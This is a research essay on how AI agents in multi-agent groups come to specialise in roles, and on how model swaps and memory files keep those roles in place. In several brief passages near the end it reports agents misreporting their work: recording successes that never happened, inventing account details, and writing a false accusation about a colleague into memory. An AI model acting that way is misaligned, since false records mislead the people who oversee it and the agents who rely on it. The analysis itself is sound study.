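Akkil and colleagues conclude that violations followed the model and not the role. Their example is Kade, the risk researcher, which committed violations in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. But the Claude version lived in the mixed town and the Grok version in the all-Grok town, so its neighbors changed along with its model. Grok's tenfold drop in violations in the mixed town is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because Grok filled only three roles there but all ten in the all-Grok town.

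Agents running the same model also behaved very differently within the mixed town. Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. The third, Anchor, committed only three, even though its role description included instructions to stir up conflict and a suggestion of physical confrontation. Neither the model nor the assigned role explains this difference.

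Each agent's prompt assigned its role and identified the model it ran on. Lovely, a Claude agent with the role of community anchor, came closest to choosing its own job. On day 12 it published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with predictions to check later, and cited earlier work by Kade, the other Claude agent. The town's official scientist ran on Grok. Claude may be inclined toward research, but the prompt also described science to every agent as the richest calling in town.

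### Teams that mix models on purpose

When engineers mix models, they usually assign the roles themselves, but the results still show whether the models have any comparative advantage. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) paired a planner on one model with an executor on another, and compared each pair with single-model teams at the same cost. Some mixed pairs gained a lot. But on software tasks, one pair that gained 44 points lost 8.1 points when the two models swapped roles. This corresponds to the third row of the posts-and-images table, and a group that chose its own roles could easily end up with the worse assignment.

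The economic example assumes that A's time is scarce. With language models, a designer can often replace B with a second copy of A, and the two copies would make 6 posts and 3 images an hour. B is then worth having only if it is cheaper than A. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested this with a strong model, Sol, leading workers that ran on a much cheaper model, Luna. Luna workers used as planners earned about 13 times as much reward per dollar as Sol workers, but every extra dollar spent on Luna implementers lowered the team's reward.

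Mixing models can also make coordination harder. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, all six mixed teams coordinated worse than their member models did when teamed with copies of themselves, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The mixed teams typically did better on the basic tasks, however. Rotating the roles in one mixed team so that Gemini became the miner brought the team's score to 8.6, still below the 11.9 that its member models averaged in teams of copies.

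*AgentFugue* (2026) had better results with agents that searched for information and shared their notes. Every model in its mixed team did better than it did alone, and the weaker ones gained most. Adding a different model also brought new search angles, which added to the group's browsing at first, while adding more copies of the same model did not. So different models may spread out over a problem even when nobody divides it, though spreading out over one search is less specialized than taking different jobs.

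### Swapping the models between seats

If Sonnet does the posting, we could find out what keeps it there by giving its place to another model. An agent's seat is everything except its base model, including its name, memory file, accounts, unfinished work and place in the turn order. The test would go like this:

1. Start a mixed group with neutral names, a shared goal and no personas, and let it work until the roles settle.
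2. Save the whole group.
3. Exchange the models in two seats with different roles, without telling the other agents.
4. Restart a second copy of the group with no exchange, to see how much roles change anyway.
5. Run both copies for several more days and compare the logged work.

If the posts move with the model to the other seat, the model's abilities or preferences are keeping the role in place, but if the posts stay with the original seat, the seat is what keeps the role in place.

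The result may well fall somewhere between, and Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, provide a way to score it. Let model X hold the seat first and model Y take it over. The shift is

$$\pi = \frac{v_{X\to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}$$

where v_X and v_Y are the models' usual behavior in their own seats, and v_{X→Y} is how Y behaves in X's. Suppose X spent 80% of its actions on posts and Y spent 20%. If Y spends 65% on posts after taking over X's seat, the shift is 45/60, or 0.75. Y has moved three-quarters of the way toward its predecessor.

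Choi and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, in which single agents worked through a series of shopping, travel or search tasks. Partway through, a different model took over with the first model's full history, and it tended to adopt the first model's habits. For example, Qwen3.5-27B normally checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's history it checked barely more often than the smaller model. When the new model received summaries instead of the full history, it picked up fewer of these habits.

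Village agents also rely mainly on summaries. But a summary that omits an agent's habits can still record its job, as in "I run the Twitter account." If the agents in a group swapped base models, they might therefore keep their division of labor but do each job in the new model's style. When Alisch and colleagues exchanged the memory and conversation history of two agents on the same base model in a running world, each behaved like the other from its next turn on. Nobody appears to have swapped different models in a group that chose its own roles.

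#### What a swap can miss

Even when a role stays with the seat, the model that first held the seat may be why the role began there. Sonnet, for example, could have taken over the Twitter account because it wrote the best posts, and kept the job because the account had followers. To learn why roles begin, researchers would also have to start many new groups with the models in different seats. *TeamBench* (2026) does this for assigned roles. It tries all 27 ways of putting three models into three roles, including those that use a model more than once.

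The notes also complicate the swap, because the old model wrote them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) treats the model that writes a memory and the model that reads it as separate variables. Researchers could have a third model rewrite both agents' notes in a plain style before the swap, keeping the facts. If the role stayed put with the original notes but moved with the model after the rewrite, the old wording had kept it in the seat.

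To test whether agents' expectations about a model affect the work they give it, researchers could tell the group that agent 1 now runs on a different model when it doesn't. If the other agents start giving it different work, they are responding to the model's name.

Researchers could separate ability from preference by testing each model alone. They would measure how many posts and how many images it can make in an hour, then let it choose freely between the two. If a model with a comparative advantage in images keeps choosing posts, it is following a preference. If it chooses posts when alone but switches to images once it has a faster colleague, it is following its comparative advantage.

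## How do memory and past work make a role persist?

The memory file is the part of an agent's seat that the agent writes itself. A task the agent took up by chance could become its job through this file, even if it has no talent for the work and nobody asked it to continue.

### From a chance task to "my job"

AI Village agents update their memory files after about 40 actions, then start a new session with most of the last one gone from their context. According to a staff message in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), an agent normally adds an entry to the end of the file and rewrites the whole file only when it gets too long. The scaffold rejects very short rewrites, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran into a minimum of 7,500 characters. The file carries over even when staff set a new goal, according to Binksmith.

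Suppose agent 2 writes posts on Monday because another agent has already taken the page. It notes that it should reply to a reader's question the next day. On Tuesday it replies, writes two more posts and notes those too. A week later, most of its memory file is about posts. When the agent has to shorten the file, it replaces a dozen entries with "I run the campaign's social media." Nothing in the file now shows that it started posting only because the page was taken. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle". Kozobarich observed that after enough summaries only the conclusion survives, and the agent takes it as given.

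A rewrite can also change the reason for a habit. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's list of repetitive discussions became a warning about "context collapse", the list survived but the original reason for it didn't. Tekofsky found that reason only by going back to the earlier version of the file. An agent that skips threads because they are dull might return when they become useful, but it has no reason to check if it believes they could impair its thinking. Tekofsky doesn't compare Gemini's activity before and after the rewrite, so it isn't clear whether the list affected how much promotion Gemini did.

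An agent can also lose a role when it rewrites its notes. Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes leaves its Twitter account out and never tweets again. Agents can search the Village's history, but an agent that has forgotten the account has little reason to search for it.

Even when a note stays in memory, the agent doesn't always follow it. On the day the agents worked on their memories, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled that it had sent duplicate feedback to a colleague although its memory file contained a rule against this. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". This account comes from an AI-written summary and may contain mistakes. Studies therefore need to measure how strongly notes about past work affect an agent's next choice.

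### An urn with two kinds of notes

The simplest model of this process is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. An agent starts with one note about posts and one about emails. It picks a task with a probability equal to that task's share of the notes, does it, and adds another note about it. If it has picked posts k times in n picks, the chance that it picks posts next is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

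After three posts in a row, that is 4/5.

The order of the picks doesn't affect how likely they are. The sequence post, post, email has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so does post, email, post. In general, the probability of exactly k posts in n picks is

$$\binom{n}{k}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

so every total is equally likely. After 100 picks, the agent is as likely to have written 3 posts as 50 or 97. Over a very long run, the share of posts settles at a value that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. If the agent had tossed a coin each time, the share would have ended up close to a half.

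Identical agents can therefore come to favor different tasks without ever interacting. Two in five will eventually spend at least 80% of their time on one task. A large group of them would score about 0.28 on the index I/H(T), within the range that fixed thresholds produce when the backlog is moderate. The urn resembles the reinforced thresholds of the ant models, except that the agent's choice of task doesn't depend on how much work is waiting.

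In the urn model, agents develop different habits but don't divide the work sensibly. Two agents will favor different tasks only half the time, as if each had picked a favorite at random.

Small changes to the model make a large difference:

- If the agent starts with ten notes about each task, three posts in a row raise the chance of another only to 13/23, or 57%. A long prompt that describes both tasks might have this steadying effect.
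- If the agent chooses in proportion to the square of the number of notes, three posts in a row raise the chance to 16/17, or 94%, and one task eventually takes over completely.
- If the file holds only ten notes and each new one replaces an old one at random, the agent eventually has notes about only one task. Starting from five of each, this takes about 65 picks on average.

The last version may be closest to the Village, where agents have to shorten their files. In this version, an agent can't return to a task once its last note about the task is gone, much like the agents that forgot their Twitter accounts.

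Some evidence suggests that agents repeat what their memory contains. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of agents in industry, describes research in which agents tended to replicate past experiences that resembled the current task. That research concerns how an agent does a task it already has, not which task it picks, which is what the urn model describes. Researchers could test the model by giving copies of one agent four notes about posts and one about emails, then letting each copy choose a task. The model predicts that about 80% would choose posts, whereas an even split would mean the notes make no difference. Agents without such notes, like those in Dochkina's free-form runs, have no record of past work to reinforce.

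### A society that rewards practice

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 18 agents for 30 rounds. The agents talked, proposed work for one another, and divided their labor among three goods. A score called division lock-in rose and then stayed high, which would be a sign of lasting roles. It reached 0.972 when all agents started with equal skills and 0.985 when each group of six started out better at a different good.

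The agents had no assigned occupations, but the simulation gave them other reasons to specialize. An agent's skill at producing a good grew by the amount of labor it spent on that good, and more skill meant more output. The simulation tracked these skills outside the language model, so the agents improved with practice, unlike ordinary agents with frozen weights. Each agent also had random tastes and a random ethical leaning, and 12 of the 18 belonged to one of two families.

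The score itself is harder to interpret. The paper defines it in two ways, as the cosine similarity between an agent's tastes and its skills, and as the similarity between its current production and its skills. Here is what four imaginary agents would score after 30 rounds if they started with equal skills:

| Agent | Tastes and skills | Production and skills |
|---|---|---|
| Makes all three goods equally, wants them equally | 1.00 | 1.00 |
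| Makes one good, wants all three equally | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Makes one good, wants only that good | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Makes all three goods equally, wants only one | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Under the first definition, a complete generalist can score 1 and a complete specialist 0.65. A high score means agents have become good at making what they want to consume, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to division of labor. Under the second definition, all four score about 1, because an agent that sticks to any mix of work gradually acquires skills in the same proportions. A high score could then be evidence that the mix persists, but not that it is specialized. Neither definition compares agents with one another, so 18 agents that all made the same good could score close to 1.

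Ji and colleagues also removed the modules that handled emotions, moral judgments and social ties. In the last five rounds, DeepSeek-V3 agents scored 0.971 with these modules and 0.979 without them. The researchers conclude that stable specialization comes largely from the language model itself. But both versions kept skill growth, which could explain the high scores just as well. In the same comparison, the researchers also report identical figures for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on lock-in and three other measures, which looks like a copying error.

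Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents scored 0.833 with or without the modules. Agents with random tastes like these would average about 0.84 by the first definition even if their skills stayed equal, so the Gemini result may reflect no specialization.

To find out whether past work alone kept the agents in their roles, researchers would have to stop skills from growing and report how each agent divided its labor. Ji and colleagues define a measure of how concentrated each agent's labor was in the final rounds but report no results for it.

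### Twelve weeks of separate histories

The six agents in *OpenLife* had no common goal, but they had months to develop different habits. Each wrote files about who it was and how it should act, and the scaffold put these files into every new session. The agent sami began one of its files with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

The agent sami wrote essays and sold a book of them for $5, while another agent, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the base model can't have caused this difference. Their separate histories might have caused it, but so might chance or early contact with people.

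To see whether the agents grew apart, the researchers converted their texts into lists of numbers that represent content and calculated a silhouette score. For each text, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is the average distance to the same agent's other texts and b is the average distance to those of the most similar other agent. The score is near 0 when the agents write about much the same things and approaches 1 when each has its own subjects. For writing that the agents did on their own initiative, it rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level into June. In their group chat it stayed near zero throughout. A study that looked only at chat, like El Kandoussi's, could therefore miss differences in what agents do when nobody is talking to them.

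The agents ran on four base models throughout, so the models alone don't easily explain the rise. But in late April the researchers changed the prompts to describe each agent as artificial life instead of a personal assistant with no goals of its own. Differences between the models may have appeared only once the agents had more freedom to choose their subjects. The researchers later changed the agents' budgets and added new modules, and they ran no comparison group without memory.

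The hub and connector positions in the same group are even weaker evidence of divergence, because they come from a single network of mentions and replies, which can't show whether the positions developed over time or were there from the start.

### Erasing, swapping and editing the notes

Alisch and colleagues' swap experiments come closest to separating the effect of an agent's history from that of its persona and account. They restarted a saved world several times, with and without changes. In one restart, they exchanged the memory and conversation history of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but left their personas and accounts in place. With Leonard's history, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages to other agents in a day, compared with 53 in the unchanged world.

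Mary, Leonard's regular correspondent, also changed where it sent messages. In the unchanged world it sent 574 messages to Leonard's seat. After the swap it sent none there and 30 to the seat that now had Leonard's history. But Leonard's old account still followed Mary, so the agent now in that seat kept seeing Mary's posts and answered them 272 times.

Inactivity can apparently persist through an agent's history too. In another swap, an agent that received the history of one that had fallen silent took no actions for 24 hours, although it took 49 in the unchanged world.

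These swaps involved only two pairs of agents, and none of the agents had a job to do for a group. The swaps also moved the conversation history along with the memory. The memory file alone might have a weaker effect in the Village, where agents lose most of their recent history after about 40 actions.

Rerunning a group from the same start also shows how much depends on history. Across Alisch and colleagues' ten worlds, 544 pairs became regular correspondents at least once, but only 23 did so in four or more worlds. That is still more than the about 12 pairs expected from the agents' general sociability. So personas made some relationships more likely, but most depended on what happened in a particular run.

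For a fundraising group in which agent 2 writes the posts, the possible explanations predict different results:

| Test | Its notes keep it in the job | Its model or persona does | Its Twitter account does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase agent 2's notes | It may choose another job | It returns to posts | It returns once it finds the account |
| Swap notes with agent 3 | Agent 3 takes over the posts | Agent 2 keeps them | Agent 2 keeps them |
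| Rerun from the first day | Another agent may get the posts | Agent 2 gets them again | Whoever opens the account gets them |

The Twitter test in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* was a rough version of the erasure test. o3 invented account details even with an empty memory, so it didn't need old notes to start inventing them.

Erasing one agent's notes may not be enough in a live group, because the other agents' memories still record what it did. If agent 3 asks it about the posts, the agent will soon learn that it used to write them. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) studied such memories in groups of six agents with the same model and prompts. A learning program used the first 40 questions to determine whose answers each agent should read, and what it learned carried over to tests on the next 40. Memory changed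 whom the agents consulted, but the study detected no gain in accuracy. Memory might similarly lead a group to keep sending the same work to one agent, even when another would do it equally well.

Researchers could test which part of agent 2's notes keeps it in its role by giving copies of the agent four versions of the file: one with a record of eight posts, one with only the sentence "Posts are my job", one with both, and one with neither. If the sentence alone is enough, a declared role can persist without past work. The urn model is the better description if only the record matters.

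AI Digest has released more than a year of the Village's transcripts to researchers, and these may also contain natural experiments. Researchers could find rewrites in which an agent dropped a task from its file and check whether it ever did that task again. Deliberate edits would be better evidence, because an agent might drop a task it had already stopped doing.

### When should a role persist?

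Memory helps when a task depends on earlier work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with linked tasks that ran over several sessions. Agents that actively managed a memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that relied on a long context alone. This result supports keeping notes, but it supports keeping agents in the same roles only if other agents can't use those notes just as well.

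The urn shows how a poor performer can stay in a job. The agent adds a note whether or not it did the task well, so half of all such agents will end up favoring the task they are worse at. Suppose instead that an agent adds a note only when it succeeds, and that it succeeds at 80% of posts and 40% of emails. Posts will then dominate its notes in the long run. By the time it has 100 notes about posts, it will typically have about 10 about emails.

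This works only if the agent can tell when it has succeeded, and Village agents have often recorded successes that never happened. They also wrote the nonexistent contact list into their files, which helped keep four of them searching for it. Even without a false note, an agent can spend hours on a small task it set itself when it should change its approach or move on, according to Tekofsky.

Notes can also keep a capable agent out of a job. In one Village game, the other agents voted out an agent called Claude Code because of a technical failure. Staff explained the next day that the failure had been real. Kozobarich reports that one agent nevertheless recorded Claude Code as "falsely claiming platform issues". An agent that later reads this note may hesitate to trust Claude Code with anything important.

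One remedy is for agents to store what happened and draw conclusions from it only when needed. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tests a design of this kind, called anti-persistence, in which agents use records of past attempts to write temporary guidance. Before deciding whether to write more posts, a fundraising agent with such a memory would look up how its earlier ones had done.

But if agent 2 has written all the posts, the group can't tell from the records whether agent 3 would write better ones. It would have to let agent 3 try for a few days. The best time is early in the campaign, before agent 2 has built up followers and unfinished conversations that would be hard to hand over.
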